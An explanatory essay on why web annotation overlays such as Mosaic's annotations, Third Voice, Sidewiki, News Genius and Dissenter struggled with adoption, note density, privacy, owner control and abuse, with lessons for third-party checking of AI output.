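# Why web annotation and dispute overlays struggled, and what that implies for verifying AI output

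## What is an annotation overlay?

An annotation overlay is software that shows notes on a web page without involving the page's owner. A note can be a comment, a correction, a rating or a link to a rebuttal. The reader's software draws the notes over the page and leaves the published page unchanged, so readers without the software don't see the notes.

The idea of an annotation overlay is older than the Web. In 1993 the makers of Mosaic, one of the first widely used web browsers, built a version of it into their program, and companies, universities and volunteers have tried many times since. Often they hoped that readers could correct a false statement where other readers would see it. Most of these projects closed or shrank to a niche. Generative AI has revived the hope. AI output, meaning text, images or code that a generative model produces, now appears faster than any group of editors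 could read it, and some of it is wrong. The history of overlays is a good part of the evidence on whether notes from a crowd, or from some other third party, can be relied on to check it.

### How a note reaches a reader

Suppose a town's website says, "The new bridge cost $40 million and opened in May." A reader who has seen the auditor's report knows that the bridge cost $52 million. She cannot edit the town's page, but with an overlay installed, she can select the words "cost $40 million", type a correction, link to the audit and save her note. Whether anyone else sees her correction depends on an anchor, a store, a client and a display rule.

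The anchor is the address or stretch of text that the note is attached to. The page's address alone would attach her note to the whole page. To attach it to the sentence, the overlay has to record where the words are, and the town may later change the page. W3C's *Web Annotation Data Model*, a format that the Web's main standards body published in 2017, offers several methods. One is to store character positions, such as 412 to 428. This breaks as soon as the town adds a line higher up, and W3C describes it as "very brittle". Another is to copy the words themselves and a little of the text on either side. In this case the overlay would store "cost $40 million", with "The new bridge" before it and "and opened in May" after it. It can then search for that text if it has moved.

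Anchoring a note to quoted text can also fail. If the town corrects the figure, the search finds nothing and the note drops off, as it should. But the note also drops off if the town rewrites the sentence and keeps the wrong figure. If the quoted words and the text around them appear twice, the note attaches to both places. Todd Carpenter, the head of a US information standards organisation, raised this problem in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, using song lyrics as an example. W3C's remedy is to let a note carry several anchors for the same passage, in the hope that one still works.

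The store is a database on a server that the overlay's operator runs, so the town cannot delete anything from it. The client is the program on the reader's side, usually a browser extension, which she must install before she can see any notes. Whenever she opens a page, the client sends the page's address to the store, receives any notes on it, looks for their anchors and draws the notes in place. The operator can therefore see which pages its users visit, which is a fair reason not to install a client. Golder (2005) built a working example for *Webbed Footnotes*, a master's thesis at MIT. A Firefox extension exchanged notes with scripts on a web server that read and wrote a database, and the reader saw small markers in the text and a sidebar listing all the notes on the page.

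The remaining part is the rule that decides which notes to show. The operator hardly needs one when the page has a single note, but a town employee might add a second note saying that the $52 million includes the approach roads, and a third person might add an advertisement. Golder treats screen space as a scarce resource that all the annotators share, and argues that bad notes do harm because they obscure the original. The usual remedy is to let readers vote. He points out that voting works poorly until enough people take part, and he designed his own approval scheme to work with few voters.

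### Pages, claims and platforms

The bridge note is attached to one web address, as were notes in Third Voice, a browser add-on of 1999, and Google's Sidewiki of 2009. If a newspaper repeats the $40 million figure on its own site, the correction does not appear there unless somebody writes it again. A page note also needs a second reader at the same address, which a web page usually has but a chatbot's answer in a private conversation usually does not.

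An overlay can instead tie the note to the claim. This requires claim matching, or finding every text that makes a known claim, however it is worded. The correction would then appear on the town's page, in the newspaper, and beside a forum post complaining about "forty million for that bridge". Dispute Finder, a research project at Intel, tried this. One note can reach many pages this way, but the software might also attach it to a sentence about the old bridge, or to an article that quotes the wrong figure in order to refute it.

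Finally, a platform's owner can build the notes into its own service, so nobody has to install anything. The main example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write and rate notes on other people's posts. This is not quite an overlay by the definition above, since the site's owner runs it. It is closely related, though, because a post's author doesn't control the notes on it and the operator still needs a rule for choosing among them.

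### Precision, recall and coverage

Three measures help in judging any of these systems. Suppose the town also has a forum with 1,000 posts, 100 of them misleading. Claim-matching software flags 80 posts, 60 of which are misleading.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 60 of 80, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of things worth flagging that the software flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- Coverage is the share of misleading items that receive a visible note. Someone still has to write a note for each flagged post, and the note has to pass the display rule. If this happens for 15 posts, coverage is 15 of 100, or 15%.

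A system can therefore be good at finding misleading posts and still leave most of them without a note. A stricter display rule also tends to raise precision but lower coverage, because it keeps out bad notes and usually some good ones.

Precision also depends on how common the errors are. In the example, the software wrongly flagged 20 of the 900 sound posts, or about 2.2%. On a forum where only 10 posts in 1,000 are misleading, the same software would catch 6 of them and wrongly flag about 22 of the 990 sound posts. Its precision would fall to 6 of 28, or 21%, even though the software is no worse. The same happens when people check AI output. As models improve and real errors become rarer, false alarms make up more of the flags.

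### The hypertext ideal

Ted Nelson began Project Xanadu, the original hypertext project, in 1960. In *Literary Machines*, Nelson (1981) described a worldwide publishing network in which a reader could call up any document and find out which other documents linked to it. A marginal note was one kind of link. Each link belonged to the person who made it, and authors who published on the network agreed by contract to give up any right to control the links others made to their work.

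Nelson also considered documents held by companies that would not cooperate. He proposed keeping the notes on Xanadu's machines and having the reader's own terminal fetch the document and the notes separately and show them together. He was describing an annotation overlay, though not by that name, roughly a decade before the Web.

Xanadu addressed the anchoring problem in a way that no web overlay can copy. Its links stayed attached to particular characters wherever later edits moved them, and an author could not withdraw a published document except by a lengthy process. Readers would pay for their time on the system, and the owners of what they read would receive a royalty of perhaps 5 to 10 cents on a $2 hour. The method for choosing which notes to show was less developed. Nelson expected a famous text to attract far too many links to display, and proposed "sieving" them by traits such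 as place, author and date, which have little to do with whether a note is true.

The Web became that network instead of Xanadu. Tim Berners-Lee's 1989 proposal for the Web included comments on documents, as Carpenter recounts, and listed private annotation among its practical requirements. But on the Web as it developed, links run one way and owners can change or remove a page at any time. Nelson (1999), in *Xanalogical Structure, Needed Now More than Ever*, complained that the Web had thrown out "stable publishing, annotation, two-way connection and trackable change." Nelson had an obvious stake in the matter, but his list of what an overlay has to rebuild from outside is accurate.

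### Twelve weeks in Mosaic

Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina wrote the Mosaic browser at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Version 1.2 let a workgroup share notes on any document on the network. According to NCSA (1993), the browser contacted the group's annotation server each time a member opened a document and inserted links to any notes into the text. The system had no security, so anyone could edit or delete anyone else's notes, and NCSA warned readers not to trust a note's content or its stated author.

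NCSA had intended the feature for small groups. In June, *group annotation server* (Andreessen, 1993) announced a server open to everyone who had the browser, with about 50 megabytes of space for text and audio notes, which Andreessen wrote he would not mind filling up. On 31 August, *future of mosaic annotations* (Andreessen, 1993) proposed removing the feature. Andreessen wrote that the protocol had only been an experiment and a better one was on the way, that the server software handled notification and its own database so badly that real use was nearly impossible, and that the public server had outlived its usefulness. A week later, *initial group annotation experiment about over* (Andreessen, 1993) announced on the same mailing list that the server would soon go down because someone needed the machine.

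Later accounts focus more on scale. In *A Protocol for Scalable Group and Public Annotations*, written at NCSA, LaLiberte and Braverman report that the public server was quickly overloaded and that NCSA had to close it to the public. Writing in 2012 for his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen recalled that the feature worked well but that he and Bina had no time to build a server that could grow to the enormous size needed. The accounts are compatible, though the 1993 messages describe several faults in the prototype and Andreessen's 2012 account mentions only the server's scale.

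The load problem arises because the browser has to query the store for every page, including the great majority that have no notes. LaLiberte and Braverman proposed to spread the work by having each website give the browser the location of the public notes on its pages. Private groups could still choose their own servers. The scheme also allowed the owner of a document to delete notes on it. It would probably have scaled, but it gave page owners control over public notes, and an overlay is meant to be independent of the owner.

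### What the 2017 standard settled

W3C approved its annotation standard on 23 February 2017. Under the standard, an annotation links a body, such as the bridge correction, to a target, such as the sentence on the town's page, and both are stored in a common file format. Any two services that adopt the format can exchange notes. The format also helps with a worry Carpenter had raised a few years earlier, that a user's notes might vanish when a service closed or changed hands, because users can take their notes elsewhere. The standard also covers anchoring, as far as that is possible on pages that change.

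Dan Whaley founded Hypothesis, a non-profit annotation service that helped start the W3C working group. In *Annotation Is Now a Web Standard* (dwhly, 2017), he named the lack of standards as one of the main things that had held earlier efforts back. He hoped browser makers would now build annotation in, so that readers would no longer need an extension. He also wrote that it was still undecided how groups should work, who may see what, and whether replies should form threads.

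A file format could not solve the larger problems. W3C specified how to record a note but left each service to work out which notes deserved to be seen. Services still had to attract readers and pay for servers and moderators, and browser makers were free to ignore the standard. If the lack of a standard had been the main obstacle, overlays should have spread after W3C published one in 2017.

### A census of attempts

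In July 2012 Whaley shared a spreadsheet of annotation tools with other developers, and Leon (2012), in *Web Based Annotation Tools*, passed it on to two more mailing lists. A surviving census, which probably grew out of that spreadsheet, lists 72 projects, 42 of them started between 2006 and 2011. Its entries run to at least November 2016.

| Status in the census | Projects |
|---|---|
| Defunct or discontinued | 19 |
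| "Living dead" | 4 |
| Struggling, briefly implemented, only announced, or never implemented | 4 |
| Alpha or beta version | 7 |
| Released | 11 |
| Limited use | 18 |
| Wide usage | 6 |
| No status given | 3 |

The count of 19 closures is too low. Markup.io is still listed as "limited use", although it shut in August 2014, according to a comment in the same row. A.nnotate has the same label but closed in November 2023. Small projects that disappeared before anyone compiled a list are probably missing. Only eight rows give both a starting and a closing year, and the median lifespan of those projects is two years.

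Of the 72 attempts, the compilers counted six as in wide use, but only Diigo was an overlay in the strict sense, because it worked over pages belonging to other people. Diigo was a bookmarking service with highlights and sticky notes, and it mainly helped people save pages for themselves. The other five were on the list because the compilers included many kinds of tool. Mendeley manages researchers' papers, GoodReader and Notable PDF mark up files that the user already has, DocumentCloud is a library of source documents for journalists, and Rap Genius hosted the lyrics that its users explained.

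The census seldom gives the reason a project ended. Two exceptions are Mosaic's annotations, whose developers did not want to run servers on the scale of the internet, and Third Voice, which did not earn enough from advertising.

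## Why did so few people use annotation overlays?

The census seldom records why a project ended, but one early builder wrote down his reasons. In 1994 Wayne Gramlich, a programmer at Sun Microsystems, built a service called Public Annotations. *Public Annotation Systems* (Gramlich, 1994) describes how anyone could comment on a document without altering it, and how later readers anywhere on the Web could see the comment and vote on how useful it was. Gramlich later told a W3C workshop that the system worked but was "a failure in that nobody uses it".

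Gramlich listed three main problems for the workshop. The service needed a modified web server, which kept it from spreading. It also required writers to publish their notes on the open Web, which company firewalls prevented many people from doing. Finally, it had no notes for groups, and he thought most people would eventually stop reading shared notes because the notes lacked editorial standards. He had no trouble anchoring notes, which his software placed by searching the document for a pattern of text.

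Public Annotations had little chance to succeed, because Gramlich stopped work on it in July 1994. Web projects had become his full-time job at Sun, and he saw a potential conflict of interest. His verdict is therefore partly about an unfinished prototype. His list of obstacles is still useful, because Third Voice removed them five years later, and Google then removed most of the obstacles that had held back Third Voice.

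### Third Voice

Eng-Siong Tan had the idea for Third Voice in 1996, while working at a government research institute in Singapore. He owed the government six more years of work in return for his degrees. According to *Readers Speak with Third Voice* (Gartner, 1999), the government let him and two colleagues move to the United States for three years in exchange for a share of the company. A Silicon Valley venture capital firm also invested, and the product came out in May 1999.

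The software was free and needed no modified web server. The company kept all the notes on its own machines, so a firewall no longer stopped anyone from publishing. Users could restrict a note to a group. Time's *New Software Talks Back to the Web* describes a frame at the left of the browser window that listed the posts on the current page. Clicking a post opened a yellow sticky note over the text.

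Third Voice eventually reached a couple of hundred thousand users. Barr Parr, an analyst at the research firm IDC, had told Gartner at the launch that the company had "a huge chicken-and-egg problem", because it was asking people to download a program that offered little to read at first. Two months later, the company was using its home page to send users to sites that it hoped would provoke discussion, but Salon's *Dangling conversations* (1999) reported that most of these sites still had too few interesting posts to start one. The software also ran only on Internet Explorer for at least the first three months, which shut out Netscape users.

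### How many notes does a page get?

To put Parr's problem in numbers, suppose V people read a page, a share s of them have the extension, and a share w of those write a note on it. Then V·s readers can see notes on the page, and they write V·s·w notes.

In 2001 about half a billion people were online, so 200,000 users made up 0.04% of them. A page with 10,000 readers would then have 4 readers with the extension. If w is 1%, which is a guess and probably generous for any single page, those 4 readers would leave 0.04 notes, so a user would find a note on about one such page in 25.

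Meetings between a note and a reader grow faster than the number of notes. If every extension user on the page sees every note, the number of meetings is V·s times V·s·w, or V²·s²·w. (The true figure is nearer half of that, since a note only reaches people who come after its author.) Here is the same page with a larger overlay:

| Overlay's users, of 500 million online | Extension users on the page | Notes on the page | Meetings, at most |
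|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 2 million | 40 | 0.4 | 16 |
| 5 million | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 million | 400 | 4 | 1,600 |

Ten times as many users produce a hundred times as many meetings, which greatly favors large overlays over new ones. Someone who installs a new overlay and finds no notes on 24 of every 25 pages has little reason to keep it, and each person who removes it lowers s for those who remain. On these assumptions, Third Voice would have needed about 5 million users for a page of this size to average one note.

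Users were not spread evenly over the Web as they are in the calculation. Because V is also squared, activity concentrates on the most popular pages. A home page with a million readers would have had 400 extension users and 4 notes. Salon did find plenty of notes on the front pages of the White House, AOL and Netscape, but they were mostly jokes, insults and advertisements. A front page also seldom contains a specific claim that a reader could correct, unlike the town's page about its bridge, which hardly anyone reads.

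Gooey, a rival launched in 1999 by the Israeli company Hypernix, shows how far user counts can overstate use. It let people chat live with others who were on the same site. Salon reported that it had 30,000 users, with no more than 1,500 ever online at once. Some weeks later, MIT Technology Review's *Taking Back the Web* (1999) reported 46,000 registrations but only about 1,600 people online at a time. Live chat is harder to sustain than notes, which can wait for the next reader, but registered users who have stopped looking add nothing to either.

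Small groups can escape the problem. If a teacher tells 30 students to install an overlay and annotate the same chapter, s is 1, and the teacher can make w as high as she likes. Hypothesis later got much of its audience from this kind of group use. A private chatbot answer has a V of 1, so raising s can't help.

### What could a small overlay sell?

Third Voice planned to sell advertisements on its own site and in its search windows. Steve Jurvetson, whose firm had invested in it, expected advertisers to pay 100 times the usual rates because the software followed its users everywhere. Salon wrote that Third Voice could learn far more about people's surfing and shopping than any single website could.

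The density arithmetic helps explain why this was a weak business for a small overlay. People open a notes panel mainly when there is a note to read, so views of an advertisement inside it grow roughly with the number of meetings, and therefore with s². The operator's costs grow roughly with s, because the operator has to look up pages without notes too, as in Mosaic. So an overlay with few users earns very little from each of them, but spends nearly as much to serve each one as a large overlay would.

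An overlay's operator can sell browsing data even with only one user, because it receives a page's address whether or not the page has any notes. Within weeks of the launch, Downes (1999), in *Third Voice*, read the company's privacy statement and found that Third Voice collected the address of every site its users visited, even if they posted nothing, and passed the information to its "partners". He thought this mattered more than the dispute over defaced websites, which got most of the press coverage.

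Downes also outlined an alternative in which users would keep their own notes and could register them with any of several independent indexes. The software would send a page's address to an index only when the reader asked to see notes. He conceded that this would earn much less. It would probably also have attracted fewer readers, because people who asked for notes and found none 24 times out of 25 would soon stop asking.

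Third Voice moved away from notes. InternetNews' *Third Voice Adds E-Commerce Function* describes a new version, due in early 2000, that underlined commonly searched words on any web page. Clicking on one opened a panel with product information, price comparisons and links to discussion groups, and the company had signed up partners including Ticketmaster Online-CitySearch and Art.com. This made sense as a response to the chicken-and-egg problem, because an underlined product name is equally useful however many other people use the software, but it no longer gave readers a way to correct a page.

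On 2 April 2001 the company stopped supporting the consumer version of its software. Its three-sentence notice gave no reason, but *Voice or Exit?*, a blog post that reproduced the notice, attributed the decision to a lack of money. The dot-com crash, by then a year old, was closing companies with much larger audiences, so lack of use may not be the whole explanation.

### Web of Trust

Web of Trust, an add-on that two Finnish postgraduates launched in 2007, did find a mass audience, with 140 million downloads by 2016. It marked each website green, yellow or red, based on users' ratings and lists of known scam and malware sites.

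Its design avoided pages with no marks in two ways. The lists supplied a mark where no user had left a rating, and each rating covered a whole site, so visitors to all of the site's pages counted towards one V. Even at Third Voice's tiny share of users, a site with 1,000 pages and 10,000 readers per page would have 4,000 readers with the extension and 40 ratings, while a single page would have 4 such readers and 0.04 notes. (This overstates the site's total because it treats every page's readers as different people.) But a site-wide mark is less precise. It can warn readers about a fraudulent shop, but it can't show them that one figure on an honest town's website is wrong.

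Web of Trust had an audience, but it still sold its users' data. In November 2016 the German broadcaster NDR reported that its journalists had posed as a data-trading company. According to DW's *German report points to online privacy violations*, a reseller offered them a free trial set of 10 billion web addresses from about 3 million computers in Germany. A significant part of the data came from Web of Trust.

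The company said it had anonymised the data it sold. The Register's *Browsers nix add-on after Web of Trust is caught selling users' browsing* (2016) reported that the journalists still identified more than 50 people from the sample. Removing names from this kind of data does little to hide people's identities, because some web addresses contain a name and others lead to pages that only one person would open. Engadget's *Browser add-on caught selling identifiable web histories* (2016) reported that the sample exposed active police investigations and the implied sexual orientation of a judge. A German data protection commissioner criticised the company for not doing enough to obtain its users' consent.

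The add-on disappeared from the Firefox, Chrome and Opera stores within days. It returned to Chrome in December with a setting that let users opt out of sharing data, and to Firefox in February 2017. The temptation that Downes had described in 1999 was real, even for an add-on with a very large audience and a reputation built on trust, though one case doesn't prove that every overlay would end up selling its users' histories. A cautious reader now has a better reason to refuse the next overlay, which lowers s again.

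### Sidewiki

Google had the money and the audience that Third Voice lacked. It launched Sidewiki on 23 September 2009 as a feature of the Google Toolbar, an add-on that millions of people already had. *Sidewiki*, a post on the blog Everything Is Miscellaneous, argued at the time that Third Voice had failed mainly because too few people installed its software, and that the Toolbar might let Sidewiki succeed. The post also raised the question, in parentheses, of why more people had not been interested in the first place.

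Several of Sidewiki's features look like attempts to raise the density of notes. According to Google's *Help and learn from others as you browse the web* (2009), a note on a passage, such as a quotation from a speech by President Obama, appeared on every page that contained the same words. This pooled the readers of all those pages, but it was a limited kind of claim matching because it would have missed a paraphrase. Google also added blog posts about the page to the sidebar, so a reader might find something there even if no user had written a note.

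When Google launched Sidewiki, it told the journalist Danny Sullivan that it had so few user entries that most of what people saw would be blog posts, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Sidewiki Allows Anyone To Comment About Any Site*. Google expected this to change once many people were contributing.

To use Sidewiki, Toolbar users also needed the latest version with its "enhanced" features switched on, which sent Google the address of every page they viewed. Sood (2009), a product manager at Google, explained that the Toolbar had long asked for the same permission from people who wanted to see a page's PageRank, Google's score of its importance. So s was the share of readers who had agreed to send Google this data. It was certainly smaller than the share with the Toolbar, but how much smaller is unknown.

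Google went on removing barriers. In October 2009 it extended Sidewiki to Chrome and Safari (Boulton, 2009, *Google Sidewiki Now Available on Google Chrome, Apple Safari*), but Chrome then had only 3.2% of the world's users, so this did not add many. Each note also had its own web address, which anybody could open without the Toolbar. Google also let site owners put a Sidewiki button on their pages, so that visitors needed no add-on (Google, 2010, *New Sidewiki “Sidebar” web element*). This helped only where the owner wanted it, and an owner who wanted comments could already run a comment section. It was a milder form of Gramlich's first problem, that somebody had to change the server.

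In September 2011, Google announced that it would close Sidewiki, which it had launched almost two years earlier. The Next Web's *Google's Web annotation experiment Sidewiki to close on 5 December* (2011) concluded that users "simply didn't take to the idea". That is a reporter's judgement, and neither the article nor Google's announcement gave a usage figure, but it is probably right. Google said its founders had wanted to build such a product before they ranked web pages, so it would have been odd to close it if people were using it.

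Google's SearchWiki is further evidence that distribution was not the only obstacle. Released about a year before Sidewiki, it let people comment on Google's search results without an extension. Sullivan called it a dud. He had found that practically no visitors reached his site from the result pages where SearchWiki users had favoured it. This is one site's experience, but he also seldom met anyone who used SearchWiki, even though it was built into the world's most popular search engine.

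### Did social media meet the same need?

Google explained in *A fall spring-clean* (2011) that there had been great innovation in making the Web collaborative, and that it would now concentrate on its "broader social initiatives". It had opened its own social network, Google+, that summer, so this explanation was partly an advertisement. PhocusWire, a travel industry news site with no such interest, took a similar view, asking why anyone would hide comments in a window that only other Sidewiki users could see when so many social media sites were available.

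Social media was probably not the main cause, because the overlays Public Annotations and Third Voice failed years before Facebook opened in 2004 and Twitter in 2006. Usenet, message boards and chat rooms may have drawn away some of the same people earlier, but a large part of the Web's audience in 1999 used none of them.

The growth of social media shows that a general unwillingness to write can't have been the reason so few people wrote notes. Margolis and Resnick (1999), in *Third Voice*, correctly predicted that the service would remain a minor niche product at best. They reasoned that the Web had become a mass medium like television, whose users wanted to be informed or entertained and would not take the initiative to write or to sift through other people's posts. But within ten years hundreds of millions of people were writing comments online, often about web pages.

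The better explanation is that writers go where the readers are. Everyone who opens a Reddit thread about an article can read the whole thread, so s is 1 inside Reddit. A Facebook comment appears to the writer's friends even if they never open the page it is about. An overlay attaches the comment to the page's address, where only visitors with the right software can see it. Social networks solved the density problem for conversation, and an overlay launched in 2009 had to compete with them for the same writers.

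Social media platforms did not solve the problem for corrections. If the reader from the bridge example posts the auditor's figure on Facebook, her friends see it that week, but someone who looks up the town's page a year later still finds $40 million and no sign of a dispute. *Web Annotation as a First Class Object* (2013) observed that Facebook, Google+ and Reddit each kept comments about a page inside their own systems. The paper called this a big problem for scholarship, but allowed that it might not be one for ordinary users of social media. That seems right. People who wanted to discuss a page had a better place to do it, which left overlays with too few people who cared about putting a correction on the page itself.

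*Observations on Annotations* (2020) still named the social networks' closed commenting systems as a barrier to web annotation. It also noted that browsers lacked built-in support, three years after W3C had published its standard. LaLiberte, who had worked on the problem at NCSA, had already written in 1996 that the main difficulty was getting some annotation mechanism into the browsers that people used.

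Built-in browser support probably would not have been enough, because Mosaic had it. In *Public Annotation Systems Related Work*, Gramlich (1994) wrote that Mosaic's private notes, which only their author could see, were fairly common, and he attributed this to their needing no setup. Workgroup notes were rare, and they required a group to agree on a server and every member to configure the browser to use it. These frequencies are his impression, not a count. Private notes also had the advantage of being useful even if nobody else had the software.

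## Who controls comments on someone else's page?

Few people used annotation overlays, but many owners of annotated pages objected to them. Within months of Third Voice's 1999 launch, webmasters and web designers formed a group called Say No to Third Voice. Margolis and Resnick reported that the group wanted to stop distribution of the software until the company redesigned it to make users ask a site's permission before posting there. Char Green, the group's director of legal research, told MIT Technology Review that the notes were vandalism. Third Voice never touched the page's files, but Green called that a "technicality" because the notes changed what the page appeared to contain.

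Eng-Siong Tan, the founder, replied that the Web was for discussion and that his software let readers "take back a little bit" of it. A reader of the website Low End Mac made the stronger case, writing that a web page gave its readers no way to disagree in public, which let its owner "lie with impunity". The town that published the wrong cost for its bridge could ignore every request to correct the figure, and readers of the page would not know that anyone had asked.

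Margolis and Resnick thought it "hardly democratic" to forbid criticism that only people who looked for it would see. They noticed that the campaign's collection of nasty notes came from the pages of Dell, CNN, the White House and other prominent sites, and included none from pages its own members had designed. Their uncharitable reading was that the group mostly wanted to protect established companies and powerful people from criticism.

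However, the same essay describes the notes from the first few months as mostly spam, humourless graffiti, links to pornography and flame wars, with some reports of better uses. The two political scientists did not count notes and relied partly on Salon's reporting, so nobody knows what share was abusive. The campaign's examples can't show this either, because it picked them to embarrass the company. Still, people on both sides of the dispute described the same kind of note, so the description is probably fair.

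### Sidewiki and the top of the list

Site owners objected to Google's Sidewiki even though it showed its notes in a panel beside the page and drew nothing over the text. Boulton (2009) reports in *Will Google Sidewiki Steal Traffic from Bloggers?* that the blogger Jeff Jarvis complained soon after the launch that Sidewiki would move discussion of his posts from his own comment section to Google, which would "rob" his site of much of its value. More than 100 people commented on his post, for and against. One feared that competitors would advertise beside pages that others had paid to promote.

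Jarvis was an unlikely defender of owners' control. Poynter (2009) observed that he normally told publishers to stop obsessing about their own sites. A commenter on the legal blog Binary Law accused him of abandoning the principles of his book about Google as soon as they applied to his page. The criticism is fair, but it does not answer his objection. He had built an audience and a place for it to talk, and Sidewiki would have split that conversation between his site and Google.

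Matt Cutts, a Google engineer, answered that comments had already scattered to other services. Sidewiki brought them back to the page's address, and site owners could use a programming interface to add them to their own discussions, which was a reasonable offer to bloggers who could write software.

Google also let owners who had registered their site with it write an entry that appeared above everyone else's. In March 2010 it let them put such an entry on every page of a site at once, which webmasters had been requesting since the launch (Google, 2010). But owners could not remove other people's entries. Proskauer's *What if I Told You Somebody Was Scribbling on Your Web Site* (2009), a post on a law firm's blog, noted that owners had to report abuse through the same form as any other user, with no apparent priority. Google's policy banned "unwanted" commercial content but did not make clear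 whether it had to be unwanted by the owner, other users or Google.

Proskauer's examples of unwelcome entries were mild. One called Microsoft "useless", and another accused Apple of lying and of shipping products with severe bugs. Newspapers print harsher things about both companies, so these entries are weak evidence of abuse. Proskauer advised companies to fill the top entry with favourable information about themselves.

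The owners' complaint about the labour was stronger. In the comments on The Scholarly Kitchen, someone who ran a journal with thousands of articles pointed out that Google did not notify owners when an entry appeared. The journal's staff would have had to check every page repeatedly for spam, report it, and wait for Google to decide.

### News Genius

Rap Genius, a lyrics site, expanded into news in 2013 as News Genius. In 2015 the company, by then called Genius, released a tool for annotating any web page. Typing "genius.it/" before a page's address brought up an annotated copy. Genius's server fetched the page, added its own code and sent the result to the reader, a method known as a proxy. The need to install software had held back earlier overlays, but anyone who followed a genius.it link could see the notes without installing anything.

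In March 2016 Ella Dawson, who has herpes and writes about it to reduce the stigma, published a post on her personal blog objecting to journalists who describe people with herpes as "suffering" from it. Glenn Fleishman, a journalist and friend of hers, described what followed in *Citation, Appropriation, and Fair Use* on his blog, Glog. Someone who disagreed with Dawson argued with her until she blocked them on Twitter, then annotated her post on Genius. Leah Finnegan, the editor of News Genius, added comments that Fleishman called snarky and hostile.

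Dawson protested on Twitter on 23 March that she moderated her blog's comments strictly and did not want notes there that she could not control. Genius gave her no way to opt out. The company's account answered the criticism by tweeting, "But your blog is public!", and compared its tool to commenting on Twitter or Facebook. Fleishman had asked that week how to exclude his own sites and got no answer. On 25 March Dawson published a second post, "How News Genius Silences Writers".

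Genius made exceptions, but not for bloggers. The Daily Dot reported that Genius had arranged for its tool not to work on some sites, including the New York Times. According to Vice's *There's Now a Script to Block Genius from Annotating Your Website*, the Times could choose which of its articles people could annotate. So Genius could have built an opt-out, and its argument that public pages are open to comment applied only to owners too small to negotiate.

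Vijith Assar, a software developer and journalist who worked at the Times, released a blocking script called Genius Defender on 28 March. It scattered invisible characters at random through a page's text before the page loaded, so Genius could no longer find the words a note belonged to and put notes in the wrong places. Assar told Vice that Genius could easily get round the script. He wanted to force the company either to respect the wishes of site owners who used the script or to override them publicly.

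On 29 March Representative Katherine Clark, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Genius's chief executive, Tom Lehman, asking him to consider how the company was enabling abuse and harassment. Lehman replied that Genius did not tolerate abuse and called the idea that it enabled abuse "a false narrative". Genius added a button for reporting abusive annotations, but no opt-out. Ingram (2016), in *Genius*, reported that Finnegan promised to be more sensitive about what she annotated, but maintained that Dawson's real quarrel was with the feedback, not the tool. At least one Genius employee conceded that personal blog posts probably should not face the same scrutiny as professional news stories.

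Other site owners kept blocking annotation after the dispute died down. In April 2017 Audrey Watters, an education technology writer, added a script to her websites that blocked both Genius and Hypothesis. She had removed her own comment sections in 2013 because running them meant reading threats of sexual violence, and she did not want comments to reappear where she could neither moderate nor see them. She also objected to a company making money from the conversation about her work, which applies to Genius but not to Hypothesis, a non-profit. She said people could still annotate her writing elsewhere or respond to it on their own sites.

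### Does criticism need permission?

Gawker's *The Outrage Over People Potentially Being Mean on News Genius Isn't News* (2016) gave the fullest defence of Genius. (Finnegan had previously been an editor at Gawker.) It argued that anyone who publishes something on the Web accepts that other people may dislike it and write about it. Dawson had compared the notes to graffiti, but people cannot use a toilet stall without seeing its graffiti, whereas visitors to her blog saw no notes. Gawker counted death threats, publishing someone's address and spamming a writer with jokes about her weight as abuse, but not a sarcastic note.

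Gawker was right that criticism needs no permission. If it did, the town could veto any correction to its page, and an overlay would be useless for checking claims. Gawker was also right that Clark's letter contained no evidence of abuse. Dawson's experience was unpleasant, but the notes that the press described were rude but not threatening.

Fleishman objected to what he called appropriation, not to people criticising Dawson. Someone who criticises a post on Reddit or another blog links to it or quotes a little of it, but Genius copied the entire page and built a product on top of the copy. He thought the copy might be fair use under American law, but he also thought courts often look unfavourably on copying whole works. This argument applies much more to proxies than to browser extensions, because with an extension the reader still loads the page from the owner's site.

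Peter Seibel, an engineer who worked on user safety at Twitter, found a weak point in Gawker's defence. Hypothesis had asked him and 12 others how much say page owners should have, and Herman (2016) quoted Hypothesis's summary in full on a W3C mailing list. Seibel said that once an overlay is popular, so many people see the notes that it hardly matters that the page itself is unchanged. The defence therefore works best for an overlay with too few users to be much use as a check. An operator can't promise page owners that hardly anyone will see a note and also promise readers that the notes will correct the public record.

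### Dissenter

The best measurements of abuse on an overlay come from Dissenter, a browser extension for commenting on any web page. Gab, a social network popular with far-right users whom other platforms had banned, released it in February 2019, partly because websites were closing their comment sections. According to Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, 85,000 users had posted 500,000 comments by April.

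*New plugin allows the far-right to 'graffiti' any website*, in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), found anti-Semitism, racism and calls for violence in Dissenter comments. One comment attached to the Washington Post's home page called for hanging all of the newspaper's employees, and 27 users had liked it. After CJR asked Mozilla and Google about Dissenter, both companies removed it from their extension stores. Mozilla cited its rules against hate speech.

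Firefox users could still install the extension by hand, and Gab soon built its own browser from the open-source browser Brave, but people now had to change browsers to get the comments built in. Rye, Blackburn and Beverly (2020), in *Reading In-Between the Lines*, collected Dissenter's entire history up to April 2020 and found about 101,000 users. If Torba's figure was right, only about 16,000 of them joined in the year after the removal. The removal probably contributed to the slowdown, but 77% of all the users had joined by the end of March 2019, and new services often grow more slowly after the first rush.

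Rye and colleagues scored the 1.68 million comments with Perspective, Google's software for rating how hostile a text is. About 20% scored 0.5 or more out of 1 for severe toxicity, roughly double the share among Reddit comments by accounts with the same usernames. If these were mostly the same people, they behaved worse on Dissenter than on Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community. But earlier research suggested that as few as 60% of account pairs with matching usernames might belong to the same person, and Perspective makes mistakes.

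These figures can't show what an overlay with ordinary users would contain. Gab had recruited people who were angry about moderation, and a quarter of Dissenter's users mentioned censorship in their profiles. Most of them also had other places to comment. Only a little over 10% of the still-available YouTube videos they discussed had comments turned off.

### Why is an overlay harder to moderate than a forum?

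A forum's discussions take place on one site, and its moderators learn its subjects and its regulars. Dissenter's comments were spread over 588,000 web addresses, an average of fewer than three each, and most pages had nobody to do a moderator's work. Rye and colleagues could not see votes on individual comments, but users could also vote on the page itself, and 415,000 of the addresses, or 71%, had no page votes.

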